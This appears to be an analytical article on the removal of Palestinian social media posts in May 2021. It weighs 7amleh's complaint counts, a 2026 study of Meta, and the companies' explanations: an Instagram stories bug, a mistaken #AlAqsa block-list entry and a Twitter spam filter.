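# Nadim Nashif and 7amleh on the removal of Palestinian posts in May 2021

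## The events of May 2021, 7amleh, and how platforms remove posts

In May 2021, Palestinians were protesting against planned evictions in East Jerusalem, and an eleven-day war in Gaza followed. During those weeks, many Palestinians reported that Instagram, Facebook and Twitter had removed their posts or suspended their accounts. 7amleh (pronounced "hamleh"), a Palestinian digital rights group, collected about 500 such reports. Its director, Nadim Nashif, blamed requests from the Israeli state, organised mass reporting and automated moderation, while the companies cited technical errors. Facebook, Inc., which owned Facebook and Instagram and renamed itself Meta that October, later commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to review its conduct.

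### From the eviction case to the ceasefire

Sheikh Jarrah is a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem, which Israel captured from Jordan in 1967 and most states regard as occupied territory. In the 1950s the Jordanian government and UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, built homes there for some 30 refugee families. Nahalat Shimon, a US-registered company that works on behalf of settlers, says it acquired the rights of two Jewish associations that claimed to have bought the land in the nineteenth century. It bases its eviction suits on a 1970 Israeli law. According to Ir Amim, an Israeli group that campaigns against the evictions, only Jews can use that law to recover property they owned in East Jerusalem before 1948 (*Supreme Court Likely To Decide Monday On Sheikh Jarrah Families' Right*, 2021). In February 2021 the District Court ruled for the company against four families, totalling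 27 people, who then asked the Supreme Court for permission to appeal.

The Israeli Supreme Court issued no decision on the Sheikh Jarrah evictions on 6 May 2021, although 7amleh (2021) dated the wave of removals from that day, "when the Israeli supreme court announced its decision" to displace the residents. Arab News' *Facebook, Instagram accused of bias by censoring Palestinian content* (2021) reported that the court had put off its ruling until 10 May, and other reports from the same week support this. A Supreme Court judge had proposed a settlement in which the families would recognise the settlers' ownership and stay on as protected tenants, and had given the two sides until 6 May to agree. The families refused. The court then postponed its ruling, according to a dispatch from the Palestinian news agency WAFA carried by IMEMC (2021). 7amleh's error is understandable because, according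 to Middle East Eye's *Sheikh Jarrah*, the court had ordered the families to leave their homes by 6 May, and the February judgment already authorised the evictions. On 9 May, at the Attorney General's request, the court deferred the hearing for at least 30 days and kept the evictions on hold, according to Ir Amim's *Supreme Court Postpones Hearing On The Pending Evictions* (2021). The error does not affect 7amleh's collection of reports, which runs from 6 to 19 May.

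Tension in Jerusalem had been growing since the start of Ramadan on 13 April, when Israeli authorities put up barriers outside the Damascus Gate, where people usually gather. From 28 April Palestinians protested in Sheikh Jarrah every day and clashed with settlers and police, according to the UN humanitarian office OCHA's *Escalation in the West Bank, the Gaza Strip and Israel* (2021). On the evening of Friday 7 May the violence reached the Al-Aqsa Mosque compound, Islam's third-holiest site, which Jews also revere as the place of their ancient temples. SBS's *More than 200 wounded as Israeli police and Palestinians clash* (2021) reports that Palestinians threw stones, bottles and fireworks and police fired rubber bullets and stun grenades. The police said they were responding to a riot by thousands of worshippers. Police also threw stun grenades inside the mosque, according to the Institute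 for Palestine Studies' daily chronology (2021). Both SBS and the Institute report that 205 Palestinians and 17 officers were wounded.

OCHA counted another 657 Palestinians injured in the city on 10 May. That afternoon Hamas, the Islamist movement that governs Gaza, demanded that Israel withdraw its forces from the mosque compound and Sheikh Jarrah by six o'clock. When the deadline passed, Hamas and other armed groups began firing rockets into Israel, and Israel began air strikes on Gaza. Jewish and Arab citizens rioted against each other in Israeli towns such as Lod. The ceasefire took effect at two in the morning on 21 May, according to DW's *Israel-Gaza cease-fire takes hold* (2021). By then the fighting had killed 256 Palestinians in Gaza, including 66 children, and 13 people in Israel, and another 26 Palestinians had died in the West Bank, according to OCHA's *Protection of Civilians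 Report* (2021).

### 7amleh and its director

APC, an international network of internet rights groups, describes 7amleh, the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media, as a non-profit that helps Palestinian and Arab civil society use digital tools for advocacy. 7amleh publishes research, including an annual report called *#Hashtag Palestine*, and takes individual users' cases to the platforms. Nashif is the group's executive director. He and Mona Shtaya, its local advocacy manager, gave most of its press interviews in May 2021.

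7amleh already had a settled view on the removals. A year earlier, Shtaya (2020) argued in *Systematic Efforts to Silence Palestinian Content On Social Media* that large amounts of Palestinian material began to disappear from social networks in 2015 because of changes in the policies of Israel and of the companies, especially Facebook. 7amleh was therefore both the main collector of evidence in May 2021 and a party to the dispute.

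7amleh was also one of Facebook's "trusted partners", outside organisations that can raise cases with the company directly, while ordinary users have only the buttons in the app. Nashif told Arab News that this status had helped 7amleh restore "tens or hundreds" of the items users had brought to it, a loose figure from the first days of the crisis. A restoration is useful evidence because it means the company did not stand by its decision on a second look, but it doesn't show what first drew attention to the post. Partner status evidently did not give 7amleh that information, since Nashif complained in the same interview that the group had still not obtained a transparent, clear system of moderation.

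The group still handles individual cases through such channels. When TikTok removed the account of the Gaza journalist Bisan Odeh in January 2026, 7amleh contacted the company and the account came back the same day, according to 7amleh's *2026 Mid-Year Report* (2026).

### How a post comes down

Content moderation is a platform's enforcement of its rules, and it usually starts when a post is flagged. Another user may flag it by choosing a reason from a menu and sending a report. Many people can report the same post, either by coincidence or because they planned to. Nashif said that an app called Act.IL organised pro-Israel volunteers to report the same posts.

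Software flags posts too. A classifier is an algorithm that sorts posts by type, for instance by scoring how likely each one is to break a given rule. A block list is a cruder tool, a list of terms, such as hashtags, that the platform automatically hides or restricts wherever they occur. Facebook's dangerous organisations policy is especially relevant here. It forbids praise or support for listed groups and people, including Hamas, and draws partly on the US government's terrorist designations. A post about the war could easily mention Hamas, or share vocabulary with posts that praise it, without supporting the group.

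The remaining flags come from governments. A state can make a legal demand, for example with a court order. It can also ask a platform to check a post against the platform's own rules. If the platform then removes the post, this is a voluntary takedown, since no court has required it. Israel's Cyber Unit, an office in the Ministry of Justice, sends requests of this second kind. After a voluntary takedown, the person who wrote the post has no order to contest in court and may never learn that a government was involved.

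Once a post is flagged, software or a person decides what to do with it. Platforms commonly let software act alone when a classifier's score is very high and send less certain cases to human reviewers. A reviewer who knows the language can see that a post is a news report or a joke, though tired or badly briefed reviewers also miss such things. A fault in a classifier or block list affects every post that fits the pattern. Removal algorithms look for patterns in material the site has removed before, according to TIME's *Inside Facebook’s Meeting With Palestinian Officials* (2021), so a reviewer's mistakes can end up in the training data. It is hard to tell from outside whether software or a reviewer made a decision. In May 2021 the law firm Bindmans asked Facebook this question on behalf of five journalists and news agencies in Palestine, according to ICJP's *Censorship of Palestinian media*.

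"Removal" loosely covers several different restrictions that users complained of in May 2021. Some are much easier to notice than others.

| Restriction | What the platform does | What the user can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post or story | Takes the item down for everyone | Often a notice citing a rule, sometimes only the gap |
| Deletion from the archive | Erases the private copy that Instagram keeps after a story's 24 hours are over | Missing items, perhaps much later |
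| Hidden hashtag | Leaves posts up but stops a search for the tag from finding them | Empty or shortened search results |
| Feature limit | Blocks live video, commenting or liking for a time | A refusal when the user tries the feature |
| Reduced reach | Shows the posts to fewer people in feeds, search or recommendations | Often nothing except lower viewing figures |
| Suspension | Takes the whole account offline, for a time or for good | Loss of access |

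Reduced reach, which users often call shadowbanning, is the hardest of these to establish. TIME reported complaints that posts mentioning "Palestine" were reaching fewer viewers than normal. But viewing figures vary for many reasons, including how often someone posts and what else is competing for attention that day. A user who gets no notice has only those figures as evidence, and confirming that the platform reduced a post's reach would require its own logs.

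When a platform removes a post, it may also give the account a strike, which can limit the account's features or reach. Enough strikes can lead to the loss of the account. Instagram warned Mohammed El-Kurd, a Palestinian writer from Jerusalem, that some of his earlier posts had broken its guidelines and that another violation might lead to the deletion of his account, including his messages and followers. If a post was removed by mistake, the strike is also a mistake, and it can keep causing harm until someone corrects it.

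Users can usually appeal by asking the platform to review its decision. On Facebook and Instagram, a few cases can then go to the Oversight Board, which the company set up in 2020 to review its decisions. An appeal works best when the user knows which post broke which rule, but El-Kurd's warning, as quoted by Arab News, specified neither. Delays also matter because a story about a protest is most useful on the day. Some people didn't use the formal appeal process. Yasmin Dabat emailed Instagram directly after her stories about Sheikh Jarrah disappeared without warning. She got no reply, but the stories were back about twelve hours later.

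Over-enforcement is removing posts or punishing accounts that broke no rule, and under-enforcement is failing to act against those that did. 7amleh accused the companies of both, saying they took down Palestinian political speech and left up Hebrew-language incitement against Palestinians and Arabs.

### 7amleh's campaign in May

In the week of 7 May, 7amleh and other rights groups published a joint statement against Facebook and Twitter, which appears in full in Access Now's *Sheikh Jarrah*. (Access Now is an international digital rights organisation.) It accused the companies of "systematically silencing" people who were documenting the evictions, and made six demands:

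- an immediate investigation, with public reasons for the removals;
- the return of all posts and accounts taken offline in breach of international standards on free expression;
- openness about how the companies decide on removals related to Palestine;
- a public commitment to resist government and court orders that breach those standards;
- detailed figures on the Cyber Unit's requests and what the companies did with them;
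- adherence to the Santa Clara Principles, a set of civil society standards under which platforms publish their removal figures, tell users why they acted and offer a proper appeal.

Most of this is a request for information. The groups were confident that the removals formed a pattern, and they suspected the Cyber Unit because of earlier cases, but they could not show from outside what had caused any particular removal. Access Now's copy has 30 signatures and ARTICLE 19's has 23, while 7amleh's log for 7 to 12 May mentions 27 other groups, presumably because organisations kept joining. Global Voices reported a petition that went further, calling on the companies to name the exact rule each censored post had violated and to stop automatic moderation aimed at Palestinian content altogether.

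Meanwhile, the Israeli government was pressing Facebook to remove posts. On 13 May Benny Gantz, then defence and justice minister, met a delegation that included Nick Clegg, the company's head of global affairs. According to his office, Gantz called on the company to remove content that incited violence or spread disinformation, and to respond quickly to the government's cyber bureau.

On 17 May, 7amleh wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, about incitement against Palestinians and Arabs and the removal of Palestinian posts. It asked Facebook to publish more about the kind of content it removed at the Cyber Unit's request, and to tell users when a voluntary government request had led to a removal or an account restriction. The second change would have made more difference to individual users, because they could have learned whether such a request was behind the action taken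 against them.

Clegg then met the Palestinian prime minister, Mohammad Shtayyeh, by video, probably on Tuesday, 18 May. 7amleh gives that date and says that Shtaya took part. Arab News' *Facebook deploys special team as Israel-Gaza conflict spreads across social media* (2021) reported that Thursday that a Facebook spokesman, Andy Stone, had told Reuters the conversation took place on Tuesday. TIME also puts it on a Tuesday, five days after the meeting with Gantz. QUT's *Social media platforms are complicit in censoring Palestinian voices*, an article on a university website, dates the meeting to 20 May.

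The main account of the meeting comes from Husam Zomlot, the head of the Palestinian mission in London, who described it to TIME. He said Facebook's executives apologised, acknowledged that they had wrongly labelled words Palestinians commonly use, such as "martyr" and "resistance", as incitement to violence, and promised to re-examine their framework. When TIME asked, a company spokesperson did not deny the apology over the Al-Aqsa posts or the commitment to re-evaluate. Facebook also wrote to Zomlot's mission that it would work to resolve the moderation problems and look into alleged campaigns to incite violence against Palestinians in Israel. It is unclear whether 7amleh's letter of the day before helped bring about the meeting; the group says only that the meeting came after the letter.

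The campaign continued after the ceasefire. On 31 May 7amleh announced that it had joined 40 organisations in a public letter to Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer. In June another campaign, which ARTICLE 19 supported, called for a public audit of the company's moderation of Palestinian content.

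## What 7amleh counted from users' reports

On 21 May 2021, 7amleh published *The Attacks on Palestinian Digital Rights*, a count of the complaints it had received from users between 6 and 19 May. The group had set up a Google Form in six languages when complaints suddenly multiplied, according to its own text in Palestina Komitee's *7amleh issued a new report entitled ‘The attacks on Palestinian digital rights’* (2022). Anyone who thought a platform had wrongly restricted them could fill in the form and attach evidence. Allied organisations helped spread the form.

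7amleh had logged 200 examples when the Emirati newspaper The National wrote about the removals in the first days of the crisis, and about 500 by 19 May. For the whole of May it had more than 700, according to Arab News' *How Palestinian-Israeli conflict changed the way social media firms deal with content* (2021). That is about 36 cases a day from 6 to 19 May and about 12 a day over the rest of the month. The peak matches the course of the fighting, but also the period when the form was new and getting publicity. 7amleh only began collecting cases this way in 2021, according to CJR's *Tracking lost pro-Palestinian posts* (2023), so it had no count from an ordinary fortnight for comparison.

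### The 500 cases, platform by platform

Instagram accounted for 250 of the 500 cases, Facebook for 179, Twitter for 55 and TikTok for 4. The remaining 12 lacked the details 7amleh needed to raise them with a company.

Most of the Instagram complaints were about deleted stories, of which 7amleh counted 134. A worldwide bug that Instagram admitted at the time may have caused some of these deletions, but how many is unknown. Users also reported hidden hashtags and gaps in their private archives. On Facebook, people complained more about their accounts. Of the 179 cases, 37% were restricted accounts, 31% deleted content and 23% suspended accounts. 7amleh said that many journalists in the occupied territories had lost their accounts.

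Most of the companies' responses to users gave no explanation, according to 7amleh. When a company did give one, it might cite hate speech or a breach of its community standards, or ask for proof of identity. A company can ask for identification without objecting to a post, so some of the 500 cases may not involve any objection to what the user wrote.

7amleh got very different results from the companies. Twitter reversed 49 of its 55 cases (89%). Instagram told 7amleh that it had restored 12 cases, upheld one and was still reviewing 26, and it left 142 unanswered.

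7amleh describes the 134 deleted stories as 45% of the Instagram cases, but 134 out of 250 is 54%. For 134 to be 45%, the total would have to be about 298. Perhaps the form let people choose more than one kind of restriction, so that 250 users reported about 298 restrictions, and 7amleh gave a share of restrictions as if it were a share of cases. This seems plausible, since someone whose story was deleted may well have had a feature blocked too.

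The four figures for replies are also a problem, because they add up to 181 and leave 69 of the 250 cases unaccounted for. 7amleh may not have submitted those 69 to Instagram by the time it closed the count, though this is also a guess. Multiple answers would not explain the shortfall, because they would raise the total. The 12 incomplete reports would not explain it either, because 7amleh counted them separately from the 250.

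This casts little doubt on whether the removals happened, but more on any claim about how often Instagram was wrong. Instagram restored 12 of the 13 cases it had decided, or 92%. Those 12 are 7% of the 181 cases with a recorded status and 5% of all 250. An advocate could accurately quote the first percentage, and the company the last. Nobody could yet calculate an error rate for the Instagram complaints because 142 cases were unanswered.

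### Whether a restored post broke no rule

Nashif told The National that when the companies restored content after pressure from 7amleh, it meant the posts "did not really violate the community standards".

He was probably right about Twitter. The company told the same newspaper that an automated spam filter had mistakenly acted against a number of accounts, and that it was reversing those actions. If that filter caught most of the accounts in 7amleh's sample, the 49 reversals mostly reflect one repeated mistake and are weak evidence of how Twitter judged Palestinian speech in general.

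In other cases the inference is weaker, because a company can also reinstate an account when the owner has proved their identity or when it wants to end a public row. It can also decide that a post breaks a rule but should stay up, and Meta has had a "newsworthiness allowance" for such cases since 2016.

In 7amleh's later data, some Meta cases recorded as restored between 2021 and 2025 came with a reply in which Meta said it had checked the post and confirmed that it broke the rules. Either Meta's form letters or 7amleh's records of the outcome were wrong, so the "restored" label is not reliable enough to support Nashif's argument.

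The inference also doesn't extend to the cases that stayed down. A post that Instagram never reviewed a second time may have been harmless or may have praised an armed group, and the fact that it wasn't restored doesn't show which. Nashif's claim is best read as a presumption about the restored posts, strong where the company admitted an error and weaker where it gave no reason.

### What self-selected reports leave out

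7amleh's count covers only people who thought they had been restricted unfairly, heard about the form and filled it in. Their reports are good evidence that restrictions happened and of what kinds, especially where they attached a screenshot, but the reports can't be used to work out the total number of removals. Many people who lost a post will never have heard of 7amleh, and some who wrote to it will have mistaken a drop in views for a restriction.

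Calculating a removal rate would also require the number of posts that stayed up. Arab News reported that Ashraf Zeitoun, a former head of public policy for the region at Facebook, argued that the volume of takedowns was mainly due to the unprecedented volume of posts supporting the Palestinian cause. If a platform wrongly removes a fixed share of posts and people post ten times as much, it will make ten times as many mistakes without becoming stricter. 7amleh's figures can't show whether removals rose for this reason or because of a crackdown. In its December 2023 report on Meta's censorship of Palestinian content, Human Rights Watch noted that the company still allowed a significant amount of pro-Palestinian expression.

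The count also can't support a comparison with Israeli users, who had little reason to send complaints to a Palestinian rights group. 7amleh didn't always account for these limits. Ten days after the report, APC and 7amleh cited "over 500 cases of censorship of Palestinian political speech online" in a statement to the UN Human Rights Council, *Dramatic increase in digital rights violations of Palestinians in May 2021* (2021). The form had collected about 500 complaints. Some were incomplete, many were unreviewed, and an unknown number may have resulted from faults that also affected people posting about other things.

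Sada Social, another Palestinian digital rights group, identified at least 50 suspended Twitter accounts that had shared information about Sheikh Jarrah. This is close to 7amleh's 55 Twitter cases and gives some support to the view that the suspensions were real and numerous. The two lists may well overlap, so they should not be added together. Marwa Fatafta of Access Now told The National that the errors infringed people's rights when activists most needed to document abuses, but the newspaper gave no separate count from her organisation.

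7amleh also received 40 reports of hate speech and incitement against Palestinians and Arabs, including messages in which Israeli extremist groups organised mobs on WhatsApp and Telegram. 7amleh said that this incitement spread offline and led to the killing of two Palestinians, but its short announcement doesn't document that link. The companies removed part of the material after 7amleh reported it. Comparing 40 with 500 doesn't show how much more often platforms removed too much than too little, because people know when their own post disappears, while incitement in a private group reaches a rights organisation only if someone inside passes it on.

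### The 2026 report on Meta

Five years later, Cristiano (2026), in *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025*, analysed a much larger collection of 3,520 complaints about Facebook and Instagram from January 2021 to December 2025. The complaints came from 7or, the online observatory through which 7amleh now collects them. Fabio Cristiano teaches conflict studies at Utrecht University, and the study came out of a three-year partnership with 7amleh in which master's students helped with the research, according to Utrecht University's *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021-2025*.

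For each case, the team recorded what Meta had done, which policy it had applied and how it had answered 7amleh. It then examined selected cases closely. Screenshots showed both the post and Meta's decision in 620 cases, or 17.6%. In another 1,809, more than half of the collection, a screenshot showed Meta's decision but not the post. The remaining 1,091 had no screenshots.

Some of the decisions are hard to defend in the cases where the post was available to check. Meta barred a journalist from live video for 90 days after a post relaying a report by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz on the last moments of the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar. Instagram took down pictures of women holding a Palestinian flag at their graduation, citing the dangerous organisations policy. An activist who posted about newborns killed in Gaza had their account permanently removed, with child nudity given as the reason.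 One case also has direct evidence of organised reporting, in which Israeli users shared the profile of an Israeli anti-Zionist activist and urged others to report it.

Suspensions were the most common penalty, at 33.7% of cases, followed by account restrictions (29.5%) and content removals (25%). The team could identify the policy behind only 1,144 cases, of which 654 (57.2%) fell under the dangerous organisations policy. Among journalists, the share was 71.1%. In many of the 1,144 cases, the researchers worked out the policy themselves from the post and Meta's published standards. Kishtwari (2026), in *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds*, took the 1,144 to be the cases in which Meta had named a rule, and so overstated how often Meta did this. The researchers' method also makes the 57.2% less reliable, because a post that mentions Hamas is easy to assign to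 the dangerous organisations policy, while a removal for a less obvious reason may have stayed among the 2,376 cases with no identifiable policy.

7amleh appealed 2,828 of the cases to Meta and got no answer to almost half. Meta reversed its decision in about 927. Cristiano says restorations rose from 17 before 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel and a new war in Gaza began, to 330 afterwards. He takes this as a sign that Meta's moderation had become less accurate, but his own tables suggest a different explanation.

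| Outcome of 7amleh's appeals | Before 7 October 2023 | After |
|---|---|---|
| No reply from Meta | 58.8% | 31.8% |
| Meta said it had removed the content incorrectly | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Restored, among cases with a clear reply | 17 of 754 (2.2%) | 330 of 747 (44.2%) |
| Restored, overall rate | 24% | 30% |

The leap appears only among cases in which Meta replied clearly, which account for 347 of the 927 restorations. The overall restoration rate was 24% before October 2023, so Meta had already restored several hundred cases by then, mostly without a clear explanation. The biggest change was that Meta answered more often and began to admit errors in writing. The smaller rise in the overall rate, from 24% to 30%, may mean that Meta's accuracy also got worse, but more attentive handling of appeals could have produced it too.

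Some of the other totals vary between the summary, the tables and the conclusion. Unanswered appeals number 1,355 in one place and 1,363 in another, and restorations with an explanation are either 284 or 308. These small errors matter less than the uncertainty about which complaints the collection includes. According to CJR, 7amleh had received more than 1,400 reports between 7 October and late November 2023, yet Cristiano counts only 1,582 cases from 7 October 2023 to December 2025. Complaints about other platforms may explain part of the difference. Cristiano mentions "sampling" when describing the method but doesn't say how cases were selected.

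He calls the pattern "platformicide", by analogy with "spacio-cide", the sociologist Sari Hanafi's word for the destruction of the space in which Palestinians live. He defines it as the "structural and intentional erasure" of Palestinian presence on social media. The Express Tribune's *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (2026) says that the study does not conclude that Meta deliberately censored individual users. That is a fair description of the study's evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "intentional". Complaints and form replies can show a repeated failure, but establishing intent would require evidence of what people inside Meta knew and decided.

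In 7amleh's *New Research Reveals Systematic Suppression of Palestinian Digital Content Across Meta Platforms* (2026), Nashif said the findings reflected "deeper structural bias and racism within Meta's moderation systems". He also discussed the study on the podcast of +972 Magazine, whose presenter expressed a similar view. In *Meta censoring Palestinian content*, Salama wrote that the suppression had been mostly anecdotal until then, but "now we have proof". Novara Media asked Meta for comment, but Kishtwari's article for the outlet includes no reply. The Express Tribune cited only Meta's earlier assurances that it was making Arabic moderation more accurate, sending posts to reviewers who knew the right dialect, and explaining its decisions better.

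The 2026 study improves on the May 2021 count by tracking thousands of appeals to an outcome and disclosing the limits of its evidence. Of the 1,501 cases in which Meta had replied clearly, the team judged 540 decisions unfair and 87 fair, and could not assess the other 874. Cristiano also states that the cases are not a random sample. But the study can't independently confirm the 429 Instagram and Facebook cases from May 2021, because 7amleh supplied the data, helped revise the draft and published the result, and the database presumably includes those cases.

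Like the earlier report, it also can't show whether Meta was more likely to wrongly moderate Palestinian content than other content. Cristiano acknowledges this and says outsiders can't find out while the company keeps its records closed. BSR had access to internal data, so it could compare Arabic with Hebrew.

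## The companies' technical explanations and Nashif's objections

In May 2021 the companies blamed technical faults for three failures. Stories vanished from Instagram, Instagram hid hashtags for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, and Twitter suspended accounts that were covering Sheikh Jarrah. Nashif and Shtaya did not believe these explanations. Meta's later disclosures and the BSR review make it possible to check some of each side's claims about Instagram.

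### The vanished Instagram stories

On Thursday 6 May, people who had been posting about Sheikh Jarrah found stories missing from Instagram. Older stories had also disappeared from their archives and from Highlights, the collections of past stories that users keep on their profiles. The journalist Maha Rezeq told Arab News that her archive had lost only material exposing what she called Israeli crimes. Instagram tweeted that day about a "widespread global technical issue not related to any particular topic". The National (2021) reported that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, apologised on 7 May for a bug that had affected millions of people's stories.

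Instagram gave the details in a second statement on 8 May, according to DW's *Instagram must protect free speech*. When someone shares another person's post in a story, Instagram deletes the story if the original post disappears. Joaqlin Estus of Indian Country Today quoted the statement at length. Just after midnight on 6 May, Instagram's systems launched an automated update that was meant to better detect whether the original post still existed. Instead, it treated all media reshared before midnight as missing. New stories kept disappearing until about 3 a.m. Pacific time, and the fault also affected much older stories in archives and Highlights. Instagram said the United States and Brazil were the worst affected.

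Nashif told Arab News that it didn't "sound logical" to compare one Jerusalem neighbourhood with huge countries like Canada, the United States and Colombia. He said the missing stories in North America covered various topics, while those in Jerusalem were about one hashtag. In Al Jazeera's *Palestinians criticise social media censorship over Sheikh Jarrah* (2021), Shtaya called the "global technical bug" and similar excuses "neither logical nor convincing".

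Nashif's contrast is weak, because Indigenous groups in North America also thought Instagram was suppressing one subject. The fifth of May was a day of awareness for missing and murdered Indigenous women. *Native American groups fight 'erasure' after Instagram posts disappear* (Eaton, 2021) reports that Jordan Daniel, who runs a Californian advocacy group, woke the next morning to find most of her stories gone, many of which had carried the day's hashtags. An Indigenous women's organisation had collected 92 reports by that afternoon, according to CTV News' *Complaints flood social media as Indigenous stories disappear on Instagram*.

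A fault affecting reshared posts could easily look like censorship of a subject, because much online campaigning consists of resharing other people's posts. Someone who filmed her own daily life but reshared videos from Sheikh Jarrah would have lost only the Sheikh Jarrah videos. Rezeq may have been in this position. She described her stories as footage and testimony from people on the ground, though she didn't say how many were reshares.

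BSR, which interviewed Meta's staff and saw internal data, confirmed that a global glitch affected reshared stories on 5 and 6 May. It describes the problem in one place as a single fault that stopped people from posting such stories, and in another as "two Instagram glitches" that affected the reach of stories. It doesn't estimate how many Palestinian stories disappeared, and the share of Palestinian complaints caused by the bug is still unknown.

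Posts critical of the Indian government also disappeared in the same period, but Access Now pointed out that Instagram's list of affected places left out India. The list may have been incomplete, or the posts in India may have disappeared for another reason.

The bug can't explain what happened to Mohammed El-Kurd. On 5 May he tweeted about the threat to delete his account. The next day he wrote that Instagram had removed many of his stories about the previous night's violence as "hate speech", although most contained no writing, and had sent him a second warning. Nothing in Instagram's description of the update explains why a story that disappeared because its source seemed to be missing would lead to a hate speech notice. A reviewer or a classifier must have judged El-Kurd's stories. Muna El-Kurd, another resident of Sheikh Jarrah, lost her whole account. According to The New Arab's *Instagram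 says 'technical issue' caused removal of Sheikh Jarrah posts*, Instagram said it had removed the account "in error" and restored it, but did not say what the error was.

7amleh's records suggest that such cases were common. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), 46% of the Instagram takedowns that 7amleh documented came without notice to the user. In another 20%, Instagram sent a notice but gave no specific reason. The bug would have made posts disappear without notice, so it could explain fewer than half of the documented takedowns, and some of those probably had other causes.

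7amleh also objected that 68% of the reports reached it after Instagram had given its explanation. "It's supposed to be done but we are still receiving reports," Shtaya said on 10 May (Gebeily, 2021, *Instagram, Twitter blame glitches for deleting Palestinian posts*). But some of those reports may concern removals from before the explanation, because people don't look through their archives every day and many heard about 7amleh's form only after they had lost something.

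If reports had come in at a steady rate, about 79% of them would have followed Instagram's explanation, even counting from the last of its statements, on 8 May, because 11 of the 14 days that 7amleh counted were still to come. The actual share was 68%, so reports came in faster in the first three days than afterwards. This would be expected if the bug had caused many of them, although the form was also new then and the protests were growing.

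Late discovery can't explain every case. Hind Khoudary, a Palestinian journalist in Turkey, showed Gebeily screenshots of posts that were missing after the fix. Some dated from April, and the bug could have removed them without Instagram having restored them yet, but others were as recent as Saturday 8 May, two days after the faulty update. Human Rights Watch describes a clearer case, in which Instagram removed a photograph of a building as hate speech. The caption said it was the user's family's building before Israeli missiles struck it on 15 May. Shtaya was right that removals continued after the fix, but the bug could still explain the earlier ones.

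### The hidden Al-Aqsa hashtags

While police and worshippers clashed at the Al-Aqsa Mosque, Instagram users found that searches for #AlAqsa and its Arabic spellings no longer showed their posts. Some had their posts removed and received notices about "violence or dangerous organizations", according to BuzzFeed News.

The National dates the start of the block to Friday 7 May. Arab News wrote on 11 May that it had happened "two days ago", but also placed it on the night when more than 200 Palestinians were wounded, which was that Friday. In BSR's timeline, the block "is reported" only on Tuesday 11 May. The complaint probably reached the people who could investigate it that day, since BuzzFeed News also says that upset employees flagged the error then. Some people at Facebook knew earlier. Over the weekend, an employee asked in an internal group why nobody consulted the company's regional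 staff before removing sensitive hashtags. Guy Rosen, the vice president of integrity, replied a day later that teams were "triaging and unblocking any issues as they come up". Complaints continued into Tuesday, so the trouble lasted about four days.

Facebook's explanation changed several times. It first told The National that it had restricted the hashtags "in error" and that the restriction was unrelated to the stories bug. On Wednesday 12 May, an employee on the dangerous organisations team wrote in an internal post, obtained by BuzzFeed News, that Al-Aqsa was also the name of an organisation under US sanctions. The Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, an armed Palestinian coalition in the West Bank, are on the US terrorist list. The employee said the policy did not call for removals when a place merely shared a name with a listed group, so any removals on that basis were "enforcement errors".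 A spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the cause was human error and that no government had asked for the restriction.

After the ceasefire, *Facebook's AI treats Palestinian activists like it treats American Black activists*, a Washington Post article by Dwoskin and De Vynck, reported that Instagram had given a different explanation. Instagram now said that its hate speech detection software had wrongly associated the hashtag with a terrorist group. In a letter to Human Rights Watch, the company referred only to "an error that temporarily restricted content", although its staff had learned more than that in May.

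In September 2022, BSR reported that a worker at one of Meta's outsourcing contractors had added #AlAqsa to the hashtag block list while copying terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigades. This caused Instagram to hide the hashtag from search results.

This explains how the company could blame both a person and software, since a person made one bad decision and the block list then applied it automatically to every post with the hashtag. But it doesn't fully explain the removals, because BSR describes only the effect on search. When an employee complained that an infographic on the events at the mosque had been removed, the company answered that it contained a reference to "alaqsa", a "designated organization". Perhaps the block list was also used by the software that removed posts, or perhaps a reviewer made the same mistake separately.

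Nashif had come close to this explanation a day before the internal post. In the Arab News interview of 11 May, he said that the platforms used artificial intelligence for removals and relied heavily on keywords, mostly connected with groups that the US government considers terrorist. He was describing moderation in general, and he spoke separately about the hidden hashtags, calling them "something new". He was also too quick to credit artificial intelligence, since matching a hashtag against a list doesn't require it. Even so, his remark was more informative about the cause than anything Facebook had said publicly by then.

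Ashraf Zeitoon (spelled Zeitoun by Arab News), the former Facebook policy head, told BuzzFeed News that the internal explanation, a confusion of names, was "a lame excuse". He said the company employed some of the world's top terrorism experts, who could certainly tell the mosque from the Brigades. He thought the real reasons might be mass reporting of the posts and a fear inside Facebook of upsetting Israeli interests. BSR's finding suggests, however, that an outsourced worker could add a term without those experts seeing it. BSR blamed a lack of oversight at Meta and recommended that the company's own employees approve such additions.

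Meta (2022) replied that it had already made this change, and Meta (2023) said it was not aware of any similar error since. This is only mildly reassuring, because a mistaken block on a rarer word could last much longer without anyone at Meta hearing about it. Millions of people use the name Al-Aqsa, so they noticed quickly when it disappeared from search.

### Twitter's spam filter

On 6 May Sada Social demanded that Twitter reactivate 70 accounts that had used the hashtag #SaveSheikhJarrah, according to Al-Monitor (2021). Sada Social called the suspensions a punishment for activists and alleged collusion between Twitter and the Israeli security services, but the statement Al Jazeera quotes contains no evidence of this. NewPress, a news outlet in Jerusalem, also briefly lost its English-language account.

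Dwoskin and De Vynck reported that the automated spam filter Twitter blamed had misidentified rapid tweeting during the confrontations as spam. Twitter had temporarily locked hundreds of accounts, and their tweets did not show up in searches.

This fault is believable. Spammers post very often, repeat the same hashtags and links, and run many accounts at once, so a filter can catch them by their behaviour without analysing what they write. People at a protest behave in much the same way. They may post a new video every few minutes under the same hashtag, while hundreds of supporters repeat it, some from new accounts. A limit that works on ordinary days can then produce many mistakes in a single evening. The filter would make these mistakes whatever the subject, but most would affect the people posting fastest.

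Twitter reversed its decision in 49 of the 55 cases that 7amleh raised, which also fits this explanation. Shtaya's objection that reports kept arriving is weaker against Twitter than against Instagram, because a filter keeps making the same mistake until engineers adjust it. But Twitter gave no figures showing whether the filter also locked Israeli accounts that posted as quickly. Its spokeswoman told Dwoskin and De Vynck that the penalties were "more severe than intended under our policies", so Twitter may have intended a milder penalty for some of the accounts.

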